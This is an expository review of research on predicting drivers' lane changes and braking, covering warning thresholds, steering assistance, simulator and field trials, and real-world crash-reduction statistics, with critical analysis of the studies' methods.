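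One remedy is to divide the network's scores by a constant before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If two manoeuvres have scores of 3 and 0, the first gets a probability of 95%. Dividing the scores by 3 lowers this to 73% without changing which manoeuvre ranks first. Researchers would have to choose the constant using drivers outside the training data, since the network looks well calibrated on familiar ones.

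Even a network that is well calibrated on balanced clips becomes overconfident in continuous driving, because manoeuvres are rarer there. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. To correct the network's output, multiply its odds by the odds of the manoeuvre on the road and divide by the odds in the training data. In the Toyota example, braking follows 40% of the balanced examples and 4.1% of the windows in continuous driving. An output of 80% has odds of 4, and

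4 × (0.041 ÷ 0.959) ÷ (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.26

which is a probability of about 20%. For a true probability of 80%, the network's output would have to be about 98.4%. The correction assumes that braking is equally common everywhere. In practice it is more common in city traffic than on an empty motorway, so a single threshold would produce different rates of false predictions on different roads.

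## Turning predictions into warnings and steering help, and what trials found

Most lane changes are safe, so predicting one is not enough reason to warn the driver. A system that sounded an alert before every predicted lane change would mostly interrupt drivers who had checked their mirrors and found a gap. Before warning, a system also has to work out whether another vehicle is in the way and how much time is left.

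### When a predicted lane change deserves a warning

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction Models and Threat Detection for Lane-Keeping Assistance* (Dahl, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Volvo Cars helped sponsor, divides an assistance system into four stages. First, sensors measure the car, the road and sometimes the driver. A threat assessment then predicts how the situation will develop and how dangerous it will become. The third stage decides whether to act, and the fourth carries out the action, such as turning the steering wheel.

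For lane changes, the threat assessment has two parts. *A Machine-Learning Approach to Reduce the Risk of Collision When Changing Lanes* (Sun and Song, 2024) treats the first as predicting how far the car will be from the next lane. The second is a yes-or-no question about whether the car would risk a collision there. If either part finds no danger, the system should not warn the driver. This check also removes many of the false predictions made in continuous driving, because the road beside the car is often empty.

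*A Lane Change Assistance System Based on Prediction of Driver Intention* (Tanshi and Söffker, 2024) describes a system that calculates the time to collision (TTC) for each nearby vehicle and warns when the TTC falls below a set limit, which depends on the predicted manoeuvre.

| Position of the other vehicle | Limit if the system predicts lane keeping | Limit if it predicts a left lane change |
|---|---|---|
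| Ahead in the same lane | 4.0 s | 4.5 s |
| Behind in the same lane | 3.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Ahead in the left lane | 3.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Behind in the left lane | 3.5 s | 5.5 s |

Suppose a car is 25 metres behind in the left lane and closing at 5 metres per second. Its TTC is 25 ÷ 5 = 5 seconds. If the system predicts that the driver will stay in lane, the limit is 3.5 seconds, so the system does not warn. If it predicts a left lane change, the limit rises to 5.5 seconds, so the system warns.

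The higher limit allows for the time the manoeuvre takes. Tanshi and Söffker treat a TTC of 3 seconds as the minimum for a safe lane change and add 2.5 seconds, the average duration of a lane change on a highway. In the example, the other car gains 12.5 metres in that time. When the driver arrives in the left lane, the other car is 12.5 metres behind with a TTC of 2.5 seconds, which is below the 3-second minimum. If it had started 30 metres behind, its TTC would be 3.5 seconds by then, and no warning would be needed.

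In this design, a wrong prediction delays the warning but does not cancel it. If the system predicts lane keeping but the driver is about to move left, the warning comes when the gap has shrunk to 17.5 metres, 1.5 seconds later than it should.

However, the system also warns drivers who do not intend to change lane. Every car that overtakes on the left has a TTC below 3.5 seconds just before it draws level, so if the system applies its limits as written, a driver who stays in lane hears a warning about each one. Predicting that the driver will stay in lane only delays these unnecessary warnings. The system could prevent them by using a higher limit when it predicts a lane change and otherwise giving no warnings about the next lane, but then a driver whose lane change it failed to predict would get no warning.

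TTC also works badly for the most familiar blind spot problem. A car 3 metres behind in the left lane, travelling at the same speed, is not getting closer, so its TTC is infinite and these limits never trigger a warning. A practical system would also need a minimum distance. An ordinary blind spot warning already covers this case.

### Silencing alarms about intended lane changes

Predicted intent can also be a reason not to warn. A lane departure warning sounds when the car crosses a lane marking with the turn signal off. It is meant for drivers who are drifting, but it also sounds for drivers who change lane on purpose without signalling. Lane keeping assistance steers the car back, so it can mistakenly steer against a driver who is deliberately changing lane.

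Drivers who find such systems annoying may switch them off. Dahl cites a US consumer survey in which 35% of users had disabled lane keeping assistance or did not use it. Dahl's project began with interviews inside the company about why its steering assistance was so often unavailable. The engineers and other staff said the two main causes were that the system did not account for the driver's intention and that it was sensitive to errors in the sensor signals.

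Suppose, as an invented example, that a car crosses a lane marking without signalling 1,000 times, 990 times on purpose and 10 times by drifting. An ordinary lane departure warning sounds every time, so only 1% of its alarms are useful. If the system recognises 90% of the intended crossings and silences the warning for them, 99 needless alarms remain. If it also mistakes one of the ten drifts for an intended lane change, nine of the remaining 108 alarms are useful, or about 8%. The driver hears 891 fewer needless alarms but loses one that might have prevented a crash. The value of silencing therefore depends mostly on how rarely the system mistakes a drift for an intended lane change.

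*Predicting Driver Lane Change Maneuvers Using Vehicle Kinematic Data*, a conference paper by Chen, Gabler and Sherony from Virginia Tech and Toyota, describes a program that looks for lane changes using only the car's movement. Some drivers wander within their lane more than others, so a fixed limit would suit only some of them. The program instead records the car's distance from the lane marking and its sideways speed for up to a minute. It then fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to these readings, which gives an ellipse containing 95% of that driver's usual behaviour. The program treats the first reading outside the ellipse as the start of the lane change.

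If distance d and sideways speed v are unrelated, a reading is outside the ellipse when

((d − mean distance) ÷ s₁)² + ((v − mean speed) ÷ s₂)² > 5.99

where s₁ and s₂ are the usual spreads (standard deviations) of the two measurements. Suppose a steady driver normally keeps 0.6 metres from the marking, with a spread of 0.15 metres, and has an average sideways speed of 0 with a spread of 0.10 metres per second. A reading of 0.4 metres and 0.25 metres per second gives 1.8 + 6.3 = 8.0, so the program marks the start of a lane change. For a driver who wanders more, with spreads of 0.25 metres and 0.15 metres per second, the same reading gives only 3.4 and counts as normal.

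Chen and colleagues applied the program to 53,615 lane changes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded everyday driving around Washington, D.C., from 2001 to 2004. The program detected the start of a lane change a median of about one second before the car reached the lane edge. In 949 lane changes that a research assistant checked on video, drivers began to steer a median of 1.8 seconds before reaching the lane edge, but the program detected the start only 0.9 seconds before. The car takes a moment to respond to the steering wheel, which probably explains part of the delay.

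The paper also reports an average error of 2% in these lead times, which can't be right. All the lead times were under five seconds and the average delay was 0.7 seconds, so the average error must be at least 0.7 ÷ 5, or 14%.

A more serious limitation is that the program starts from a known lane crossing and searches the five seconds before it. Every event in the test was a lane change, so the test did not measure how often the program gives false detections. The results also do not show that the program can tell intended lane changes from drifts. A driver who is falling asleep also leaves the ellipse, so the method detects unusual movement and needs other evidence to establish intent. Chen and colleagues did not test alarms on drivers.

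A driver's gaze could help show whether a lane departure is intended. In *Intention-Aware Lane Keeping Assist Using Driver Gaze Information* (2023), Dahl, Rodrigues de Campos and Fredriksson trained a neural network to trigger steering only for unintended departures. They tested it on real-world recordings of normal driving, unintended departures and lane changes without a turn signal. Adding gaze data improved performance, especially for the unsignalled lane changes, where an ordinary system is most likely to interfere. Predicting intention more than one second ahead remained difficult.

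A one-second prediction is at the short end of what lane keeping assistance needs, which Dahl estimates to be 1 to 1.75 seconds. According to Dahl, the driver must always be able to overpower the steering, so the system can apply only a limited force and needs time to bring the car back. Acting earlier would allow gentler steering, but the system would intervene more often when the driver was in full control.

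These results also depend on how the researchers labelled intent. In Dahl's thesis, a departure counts as unintended if the car crosses the marking by no more than half its width and is back in its lane within four seconds. A driver who steers around an object on the road and returns therefore counts as having drifted. Dahl recognises this problem but would rather include such cases than risk missing a real drift. That choice makes sense for safety, but some drivers would feel the car steering against a deliberate movement. The recordings came from trained drivers, who may look around and hold their lane differently from the general public.

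Sun and Song found a similar benefit from gaze when they predicted the car's path in dangerous lane changes. Their network made better predictions on recorded data when they added the zone where the driver was most probably looking. Neither study measured how drivers respond when a system with gaze data warns them or steers for them.

### A trial of warnings that use predicted intent

Tanshi and Söffker tested their warning system on 44 drivers in a driving simulator. The drivers were 27 years old on average, and 39 were men. Half drove with the warnings and half without.

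The simulator had a fixed seat, and its screens covered 270 degrees around the driver. Each person drove the same kind of foggy three-lane highway three times, for 25 to 30 minutes each. The researchers made half the surrounding vehicles drive aggressively to create enough dangerous situations to trigger warnings. When the system warned, an image appeared in the driver's forward view for two seconds to show where the danger was, and a voice said "collision risk".

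For each driver, the researchers divided the number of manoeuvres with a time to collision (TTC) below a given limit by the total number of manoeuvres of that type. They counted a TTC below one second as a near miss or an accident. The results varied with the manoeuvre and the position of the other vehicle.

| Manoeuvre | Significantly better with warnings | Significantly worse with warnings |
|---|---|---|
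| Left lane change | Vehicle ahead in the same lane | Vehicles behind in the same lane and behind in the left lane |
| Right lane change | Vehicles ahead and behind in the right lane | Vehicle ahead in the same lane |

The abstract reports a lower risk of collision during lane changes in both directions but omits the worse results. One of these is for a driver moving left while a vehicle approaches from behind in the left lane. This is the situation in the worked example above, and one where an intent-based warning should help most.

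Tanshi and Söffker conclude that drivers mostly ignored the warnings in the cases with worse results. About 30% of the warned drivers said they had ignored some warnings because they were anticipating what other vehicles would do. For example, a car a safe distance behind in the same lane might pull out to overtake just as the driver wants to change lanes. Ignoring the warnings would explain why warned drivers did no better than unwarned drivers, but not why they did worse. Perhaps the images and voice distracted them, or they relied on the system and checked their mirrors less. The trial measured TTC and opinions but not where drivers looked, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right.

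The warned group also started the main drives with about 40 minutes' more experience of the simulator, which alone could have reduced its near misses. Its drivers had attended an earlier session, with about 10 minutes of practice and 30 minutes on a similar highway, so that the system could learn their habits. Both groups then had 10 minutes of practice before the main drives.

Even if the groups had been equally experienced, the trial could not have shown the value of predicting intent, because no group received the same warnings without the prediction. Any benefit could have come from warnings about nearby vehicles, which an ordinary system can also give. Separating the two effects would require a third group whose warnings used one fixed TTC limit for each position, whatever the predicted manoeuvre.

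The number of comparisons also makes individual results less reliable. Tanshi and Söffker compared the groups for several vehicle positions, three manoeuvres and a series of TTC limits 0.5 seconds apart. If the groups did not differ, 12 independent comparisons would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95¹²). Tanshi and Söffker mention no correction for this. Six significant differences may be too many to be due to chance, but they are not all in the same direction.

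### How much did the system predict?

The predictor in this trial was a random forest, so the results are not direct evidence about the recurrent and video networks in earlier sections. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the data, such as whether the steering angle is above a certain value. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the examples, and the system combines the trees' votes to predict the manoeuvre. Before the vote, the system converts most measurements into degrees of membership in overlapping groups. For example, a speed might count as 40% "medium" and 60% "high".

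Tanshi and Söffker trained a separate forest for each driver. Each forest received 24 measurements, including the car's speed and steering angle, the distance and TTC to surrounding vehicles, and the turn signal. The forests had no data on the driver's head or eyes.

In earlier work, the researchers had found an accuracy of more than 99% for this method, but they labelled a lane change as starting when the driver switched on the turn signal, and the signal was also one of the inputs. The forest could therefore identify a signalled lane change from the signal alone, which is the same information that an ordinary blind spot warning uses. If the driver did not signal, the label covered the last 2.5 seconds before the centre of the car entered the new lane. In the gentle lane change from earlier sections, the car would already be moving sideways by then. The paper does not report how often drivers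 signalled in the trial, so it is unclear how many warnings depended on real anticipation.

The drivers' comments also suggest that predictions came late. The system showed an image of approval when a predicted manoeuvre looked safe, which required a TTC two seconds above the warning limit. More than half of the drivers did not find this image useful for lane changes, because they had usually almost finished the manoeuvre when it appeared. Tanshi and Söffker attribute the delay to the extra two seconds, but late predictions would also delay the image, and the warnings depend on the same predictions.

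At least 75% of drivers still rated the system as helpful and its warnings as timely, and more than 70% considered it desirable for everyday use. They gave only average ratings to its effect on their own performance, which fits the near-miss data better.

### Steering towards the predicted lane

A system can also help the driver carry out a predicted manoeuvre. *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that applies a continuous turning force (torque) to the steering wheel. The force normally guides the car along the middle of the lane. Without a prediction of intent, it would resist a driver who wanted to change lane.

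The predictor is a GRU network that reads the last three seconds of data, 60 times a second. Its six inputs are the driver's head angle and the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle, heading and distance to the next lane. It predicts whether the car will cross a lane boundary within the next three seconds. Yan and colleagues trained it on 432 lane changes made by nine people in a simulator. It was right 94.8% of the time on later driving by three of the same people, so this test did not include new drivers.

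When the network predicts a lane change, the system plans a smooth curve into the next lane. The length of the curve is the car's speed multiplied by the intended duration, so a six-second lane change at 70 kilometres per hour covers about 117 metres. The system then steers towards this path while the driver keeps hold of the wheel.

A wrong prediction could push the car towards a lane the driver doesn't want to enter. The system therefore compares the driver's torque with its own. If the two have opposed each other strongly enough over the last second, it concludes that it is following a different path from the driver and reduces its help according to

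K(t) = (K₀ ÷ 2) × (1 − tanh[4(t − 1)])

Here K₀ is the strength of the help when the system detects the disagreement, and t is the time since then in seconds. The formula makes the change smooth but slow to begin. After half a second, the help still has 98% of its original strength. It falls to 50% after one second and 2% after one and a half. The driver must therefore resist almost the full torque for at least the first half second, although the maximum torque is low enough to overcome. The system then plans a path back to the current lane and restores its help.

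Yan and colleagues tested the system on ten men and two women, with an average age of 24. The volunteers drove along a straight two-lane expressway in a simulator with a fixed seat, where slower vehicles ahead gave them a reason to change lane. Each volunteer drove once without help and six times with it, once with each combination of strong or weak torque and a planned lane change of four, six or eight seconds. The strong torque could steer the car by itself, and the weak torque was at most 40% as strong.

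| Torque | Planned duration | Time to change lane, compared with no help | Overshoot in the new lane, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 s | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Strong | 6 s | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Strong | 8 s | Shorter | Less |
| Weak | 4 s | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Weak | 6 s | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Weak | 8 s | No significant difference | More |

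Drivers also kept a steadier position between lane changes with either level of torque. Their ratings of mental workload did not change significantly. The strong four-second setting made drivers apply more force and turn the wheel further, apparently because it steered for a faster lane change than they wanted. Yan and colleagues consider the strong six-second setting the best overall compromise, although its effect on overshoot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

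The steadier lane position is not evidence that predicting intent helps, because torque towards the middle of the lane would be expected to steady the car with or without a prediction. No one in the trial drove with lane keeping help alone. The faster lane changes are more relevant, since the system could help with them only after predicting them. But faster lane changes are not necessarily safer. The trial did not test whether drivers avoided vehicles in the next lane, and Yan and colleagues leave more complicated traffic to future work.

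Practice may also have affected these results. Drivers always did the unassisted drive first, so they were more used to the simulator in all six assisted drives. The researchers varied the order of the assisted drives, which makes comparisons among those six more reliable than comparisons with unassisted driving. The statistical tests for lane changes treat about 660 manoeuvres as independent, although they came from only 12 people. Manoeuvres by the same person tend to be alike, so the p-values make the results look more certain than they are.

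According to Yan and colleagues, the system responded properly each time it detected a disagreement. In one case they describe, it wrongly predicted a lane change, the driver resisted, and the steering help faded before the system returned to lane keeping. They do not report how many predictions were wrong or whether any disagreement went undetected. Disagreements were most common with the four-second settings, especially just after a lane change.

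Emergencies are harder for the system to handle. If a driver swerves to avoid an obstacle and the network has not predicted a lane change, the system at first applies torque to keep the car in its lane. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the strong setting could slightly increase the risk of a collision, citing an earlier simulator study of lane keeping torque. If the network does predict the swerve, the torque could help the driver turn faster. They tested neither situation in this trial.

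### Adapting help to the driver's style

Some systems adapt to how a person usually drives instead of predicting what that person will do next. *Personalized Lane-Change Assistance System With Driver Behavior Identification* (2018), by Zhu and colleagues, describes one that groups drivers by their behaviour and adjusts its warnings and steering to each group. According to Tanshi and Söffker, Zhu and colleagues classified lane changes as cautious, normal or aggressive and tested the warnings on three people in a simulator.

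Tanshi and Söffker describe the result as a reduced risk of lane-change collisions, but note that three drivers are too few for a general conclusion. The 2018 paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, that the system can meet different drivers' needs "without sacrificing safety", which does not imply that risk fell. Even a clear reduction would not show what predicting the next manoeuvre adds, because the system identifies a driving style.

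*Personalized Human-Machine Cooperative Lane-change Based on Recurrent Neural Network* (Zhu, Han and Zhao, 2020) applies the same idea to steering. Drivers shared control with a standard lane-change program and with one adapted to them. The standard program tended to interfere with the driver, while the adapted one reduced conflict and made the task less demanding. The adapted program helped people with unusual driving habits most. This suggests that steering help has to match how a driver changes lanes as well as the decision to do so, which fits the extra effort that Yan and colleagues measured with the strong four-second setting.

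Two studies from 2025 test lane-change and overtaking warnings, but they do not settle the value of predicting the driver's intent. *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* (2025) compares a new warning with both no warning and a warning based on TTC, a comparison that Tanshi and Söffker's trial lacks. Behaviour with the new warning was closer to normal driving than behaviour with the TTC warning, which the researchers interpret as a smoother response. This is an advantage only if the dangerous manoeuvres change, because driving would also stay normal if everyone ignored the warning.

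The paper reports better safety for individual vehicles and better traffic flow. When lane-changing vehicles with the system made up 5% of traffic, throughput was 2.7% higher than without warnings and 0.7% higher than with time-to-collision (TTC) warnings. The throughput gains alone would not show that a driver is less likely to crash.

*You Shall Not Pass* (2025) describes an assistant for overtaking on country roads, where the danger is often an oncoming car that the driver can't yet see. The assistant predicts whether the driver will be able to see far enough ahead to overtake safely. The researchers used a virtual-reality simulator to study how drivers use the assistant and whether they accept it. It advises drivers before they decide to overtake, so it can be useful without predicting their decision, and a good assessment of the road may be enough for some manoeuvres.

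### Where the safety claim comes from

Papers on driver prediction often present its safety benefit as established. Olabiyi and colleagues, who developed Toyota's bidirectional network, cite 11 works for their claim that several recent studies "have demonstrated" that systems aware of drivers' intentional behaviour will be very helpful. They describe the benefit as "early notification to further mitigate dangerous driving maneuvers".

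Earlier sections covered three of these systems, by Morris and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Oliver and Pentland. The results described there are about how often, how early or how accurately each system predicted a manoeuvre. They do not show that drivers behaved more safely after a warning.

Olabiyi and colleagues' own descriptions of five others also concern prediction or modelling:

- Ortiz and colleagues (2011) used speed and traffic light data to predict braking within a three-second window.
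- Angkititrakul and colleagues (2011) used the car's rotation and steering angle to analyse lane departures.
- Xu and colleagues (2012) modelled lane changes from speed, steering angle and GPS data.
- Liebner and colleagues (2012) inferred drivers' intentions near junctions from the movement of the car.
- Kurt and colleagues (2010) modelled intention from the car's path.

The work by Angkititrakul and colleagues comes closest to testing driver assistance, because its title refers to lane departure warning. A better model could reduce false alarms, which would be a benefit, but fewer false alarms would not be evidence that drivers avoid dangerous manoeuvres when warned early.

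The titles of the remaining three papers suggest similar aims. Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2014) predicted manoeuvres, Maye and colleagues (2011) had a system learn driving behaviours as it ran, and Miyajima and colleagues (2007) evaluated a model of driving behaviour by using it to identify drivers. All this research needs measurements of how people drive as input for a model. Neither these titles nor Olabiyi and colleagues' descriptions indicate a comparison between drivers who received early notice and drivers who did not.

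Olabiyi and colleagues did not make that comparison either. They tested their network on recordings, and no driver received an alert from it. They concluded that accurate predictions will make it possible to "effectively alert drivers", which is a reasonable expectation about a future system. Seven years later, Tanshi and Söffker wrote that previous studies had still not used drivers' intended lane changes to decide when to warn them.

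## What earlier warnings and ordinary crash warnings have achieved

Ordinary crash warnings react to a hazard, such as a closing gap or a wheel crossing a lane marking. They do not predict what the driver is about to do, so their results are only indirect evidence about intent prediction. But those results can show whether an extra second of notice helps and whether warnings reduce crashes at all. Researchers have studied these warnings on real roads and in millions of crash records, whereas the trials of intent-based help in the previous section involved a few dozen people in simulators.

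### What an extra second is worth

Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, measured the value of about a second's extra notice when the car ahead brakes. They put 120 drivers in a moving simulator and told them they were there to judge its realism. Occasionally a voice asked the driver to press a button near the mirror and count how often the number 4 appeared on a fast-changing display. Twice, the button press also made the car ahead brake hard, while other traffic made it difficult to steer around it.

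A third of the drivers received no warning. Another third received a tone and an icon about 0.15 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, and the rest received the same warning after about 1.3 seconds.

| | No warning | Late warning | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking events that ended in a collision | 45.5% | 22.5% | 8.8% |
| Average time until the driver released the accelerator | 2.21 s | 2.10 s | 1.35 s |
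| Average impact speed, counting avoided collisions as zero | 4.74 m/s | 1.68 m/s | 0.88 m/s |

The early warning came 1.2 seconds before the late one, but drivers released the accelerator only 0.75 seconds sooner. They took longer to respond to the early warning, perhaps because the gap had not yet closed much when they looked up. A warning based on predicted intent would come earlier still, so drivers might lose even more of the extra time by responding slowly.

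The late warning halved the number of collisions, although the average driver released the accelerator only 0.1 seconds sooner than without a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning may have helped mainly the drivers slowest to react, who were the most likely to crash.

Lee and colleagues also report that the early warning reduced the severity of collisions by 96.5%, which overstates the benefit. They appear to have squared the ratio of the average impact speeds with the early warning and with no warning, since (0.88 ÷ 4.74)² is 3.4%. But those averages count every avoided collision as zero. Dividing each average by the share of events that ended in a collision gives an impact speed of about 10 metres per second in both cases. On these figures, total impact energy fell by roughly 82%, about as much as the number of collisions.

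Experience also made a large difference. Across all groups, 38.3% of first braking events ended in a collision, compared with 12.5% of second events. Drivers on real roads have rarely had a near-collision a few minutes earlier.

Some drivers ignored the warnings. Lee and colleagues did not establish why, but they point out that if these drivers did so out of distrust, needless alarms in everyday driving would lead more people to ignore warnings. Their experiment could not test this, because each driver faced only two emergencies in a single session.

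*Effect of Warning Timing on Collision Avoidance Behavior* (McGehee, Brown and colleagues, 2002) describes a smaller experiment in the same simulator, in which a stationary vehicle was suddenly revealed to 30 distracted drivers. Ten drivers got a warning that allowed 1.5 seconds to react, ten got one that allowed 1.0 seconds, and ten got none. The drivers with the earlier warning released the accelerator sooner and had fewer and less severe crashes than either of the other groups.

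### Notice that a light is about to change

In both experiments the hazard already existed when the warning sounded. Other researchers have tested warnings of events that have not happened yet. The Association for Psychological Science's *Advance Warning for Light Changes Could Make Intersections Safer* summarises research from 2014 in which Leo Gugerty and colleagues at Clemson University warned drivers that a green light was about to end. The warnings were for drivers who would otherwise see the light turn yellow while in the "dilemma zone", where stopping and driving on seem about equally risky.

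In the first of two simulator studies, 80 people each drove through 36 high-speed junctions. Three groups received a warning 1.5 or 3 seconds before the green light ended, from flashing poles along the road, a flashing sign, or a display with loud beeps in the car. A fourth group received none. Warned drivers stopped more often in the dilemma zone and braked more gently. Most slowed early instead of speeding up to beat the light. They also slowed at junctions where the light stayed green and no warning came, so the warnings made them more cautious in general.

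The researchers had designed the warnings to be conspicuous and reliable, so the study did not test how drivers respond to warnings they distrust. Earlier field studies had found a different problem with roadside lights that always flashed before the green ended. Drivers sometimes sped up when they saw the lights were not flashing. Drivers might likewise take the absence of an intent-based warning to mean that the next lane is clear, when the system has failed to predict their lane change.

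*In-vehicle stopping decision advisory system for drivers approaching a traffic signal* describes a test of more direct advice. Twenty people each drove through 28 traffic lights in a simulator, half of them with a system that indicated whether they needed to stop. Red-light violations fell by 96%. The share of lights that drivers crossed fell by only 6%, which was not statistically significant, so drivers were not just stopping at every light. The system based its advice on the time left in the green phase. A predictor of driver intent has no such timetable, so its advice would be wrong much more often.

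### How drivers changed their habits in field tests

Field tests show how people respond to warnings over several weeks. *Field Test Results of a Road Departure Crash Warning System*, by LeBlanc, Sayer and colleagues, covers 78 people in Michigan who each used a test car as their own for four weeks. The car could warn drivers when they drifted out of their lane or approached a curve too fast. In the first week, it recorded its alerts without giving them to the driver.

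Once the alerts were on, the share of lane changes without a turn signal fell by 43% on freeways and 24% on other roads. In steady driving, the cars came within 10 centimetres of a lane edge half as often in the fourth week as in the first. The curve warnings had no clear effect, but few drivers took curves fast enough to need them. *Road Departure Crash Warning System Field Operational Test*, the full report by LeBlanc, Sayer and colleagues (2006), found that drivers generally liked the lane warnings but had mixed opinions of the curve warnings.

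The turn signal switched off the lane alerts, so some drivers may have signalled more just to avoid them. Other road users benefit from the extra signalling either way, but it does not prove that drivers were paying more attention.

The researchers also reviewed samples of the alerts, and many of the needless ones related to what the driver intended to do. A third of the lane alerts came during lane changes without a turn signal, and another 17% were false. About half of the curve alerts were for a curve the driver never took, sometimes because the system had predicted the wrong branch of the road. Predicting lane changes and turns could prevent some of these alerts, as the previous section described for lane keeping.

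*Safety Impact of an Integrated Crash Warning System*, by Nodine, Lam and colleagues, describes a later test that combined warnings about rear-end collisions, curves, lane changes and drifting. In the test, 108 people took turns using 16 cars for about 40 days each, with no warnings for the first 12 days.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes with a turn signal | 62% | 75% |
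| Times the car left its lane, per 100 miles | 38.7 | 30.6 |
| Average time outside the lane | 2.72 s | 2.64 s |
| Gap to the car ahead, away from freeways | 2.05 s | 1.98 s |
| Alerts during which the driver was doing something else | 52% | 54% |

All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. The shorter gap to the car ahead could mean that drivers were relying on the warnings, but the decrease is small. In both road tests the period without warnings always came first, so practice with the car may explain some of the changes.

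Heavy-truck drivers also changed their habits, though less consistently. *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Heavy-Truck Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation* (Nodine, Lam and colleagues, 2011) followed 18 professional drivers in ten trucks for ten months. With the warnings on, drivers unintentionally crossed lane boundaries 15% less often at speeds above 55 miles per hour. Long-distance drivers used their turn signals 5% more at higher speeds. Eight of them also spent more time eating, drinking or talking on the phone, without any measurable effect on their driving.

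The truck system often gave false alerts. Of its alerts about stationary objects, 97% were for things outside the truck's path, such as bridges and signs. More than half of the urgent alerts about lane changes came when there was no vehicle in the next lane, mostly because the radar picked up reflections from the trailer. Even so, 15 of the 18 drivers said they would prefer to drive a truck with the system. The drivers were volunteers with good safety records at a company that made safety a priority, so other drivers might be less patient.

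### From near-crashes to projected savings

The car test recorded three crashes, far too few to measure a change in the crash rate. Nodine and colleagues therefore counted near-crashes, in which the driver had to react strongly to a real threat. The overall near-crash rate fell only slightly, from 9.6 to 9.2 per 1,000 miles. Near-crashes during lane changes fell by 33%, from 2.12 to 1.43 per 1,000 miles, and those in which the car was leaving the road fell by 19%.

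The way the researchers selected drivers for this comparison makes the reductions doubtful. They included only drivers who had near-crashes both with and without the warnings, and the two periods were of different lengths. Drivers covered about 630 miles on average without warnings and 1,340 miles with them. Suppose the warnings do nothing and every driver averages one lane-change near-crash per 1,000 miles. Many drivers will have none in the first 630 miles, and the comparison leaves them out. Those who remain have had at least one, which over 630 miles is already a rate of 1.6 per 1,000. If near-crashes happen at random at a rate of r per 1,000 miles, the average rate among drivers who have at least one in m thousand miles is

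r ÷ (1 − e^(−rm))

With r = 1, this gives 2.1 for the shorter period and 1.4 for the longer one, an apparent fall of 37% even though the warnings are assumed to have no effect. About 37 of the 108 drivers would qualify for the comparison. The real comparison also included 37 drivers, and its rates were almost the same. Real drivers differ in mileage and skill, so the close match is partly luck. But selection alone could have produced the whole reduction, and it also affects the figure for cars leaving the road.

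The projected savings build on these rates. For each type of warning, the researchers calculated effectiveness as

1 − (near-crash rate with warnings ÷ near-crash rate without warnings)

and multiplied it by the number of relevant crashes in the United States each year. They concluded that fitting the system to every car and light truck could prevent between 162,000 and 788,000 crashes a year. This assumes that crashes fall in proportion to near-crashes. It also includes up to 450,000 rear-end crashes, although the direct comparison found no significant change in rear-end near-crashes.

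The estimate for heavy trucks, 3,000 to 13,000 crashes prevented a year, has an even weaker basis. Nodine and colleagues derived it from the number of alerts, assuming that fewer alerts meant a lower crash risk. With the warnings on, alerts about drifting fell by 21% on the left and 17% on the right, and alerts about moving vehicles ahead fell by 12%. But 90% of the drift alerts came when drivers crossed a lane boundary without signalling, so drivers could have reduced them simply by signalling more. Nodine and colleagues had too little data to estimate how many lane-change crashes the warnings prevented.

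### What crash records show

The largest studies of real crashes come from PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers that links crash reports to records of each car's equipment. PARTS lacks mileage data for each car, so it compares two types of crash. For automatic emergency braking, it counts how often a car hits the one in front and how often another car hits it from behind. The equipment should affect only the first count, so the second indicates how much the car is driven.

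As an invented example, suppose cars without automatic braking hit the car in front 1,000 times for every 1,000 times another car hits them from behind. Cars with automatic braking do so 500 times for every 1,000. The estimated reduction is

1 − (500 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 1,000) = 50%

PARTS also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. But the method would overstate the benefit if automatic braking stopped cars so abruptly that others ran into them, because the second number would then rise.

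*Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, an early PARTS study by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, covered cars with only a forward collision warning as well as cars that could also brake automatically. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives newer figures for braking and lane assistance, based on 98 million vehicles and crash reports from 16 states.

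| Equipment | Type of crash | Reduction | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning only | Hitting the car in front | 16% | Aukema and colleagues |
| Forward collision warning and automatic braking | Hitting the car in front | 49% | Aukema and colleagues |
| Forward collision warning and automatic braking | Hitting the car in front | 49% | PARTS |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road, no other vehicle involved | 2%, not significant | PARTS |
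| Lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance | Leaving the road, no other vehicle involved | 5% | PARTS |
| The same, with lane centring | Leaving the road, no other vehicle involved | 4% | PARTS |

Adding automatic braking to the warning tripled the estimated reduction. A warning works only if the driver reacts in time, whereas automatic braking can act when the driver does not. Predicting intent might make a warning more timely, but the driver would still have to react. The 16% figure is becoming dated. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) did not update it, because few newer models had the warning without automatic braking.

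Automatic braking has improved over time. It reduced front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% in vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. Across all model years, it reduced crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3% and those with serious or fatal injuries by 41.8%. PARTS suggests that the most severe crashes may involve speeds or driver impairment that the systems cannot handle. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced injury crashes by only 8.5%.

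The lane results exclude the crashes that matter most for intent prediction. PARTS could not tell from the reports which car in a sideswipe had left its lane, so it studied only crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Its figures therefore provide little evidence about drivers who move left into an occupied lane.

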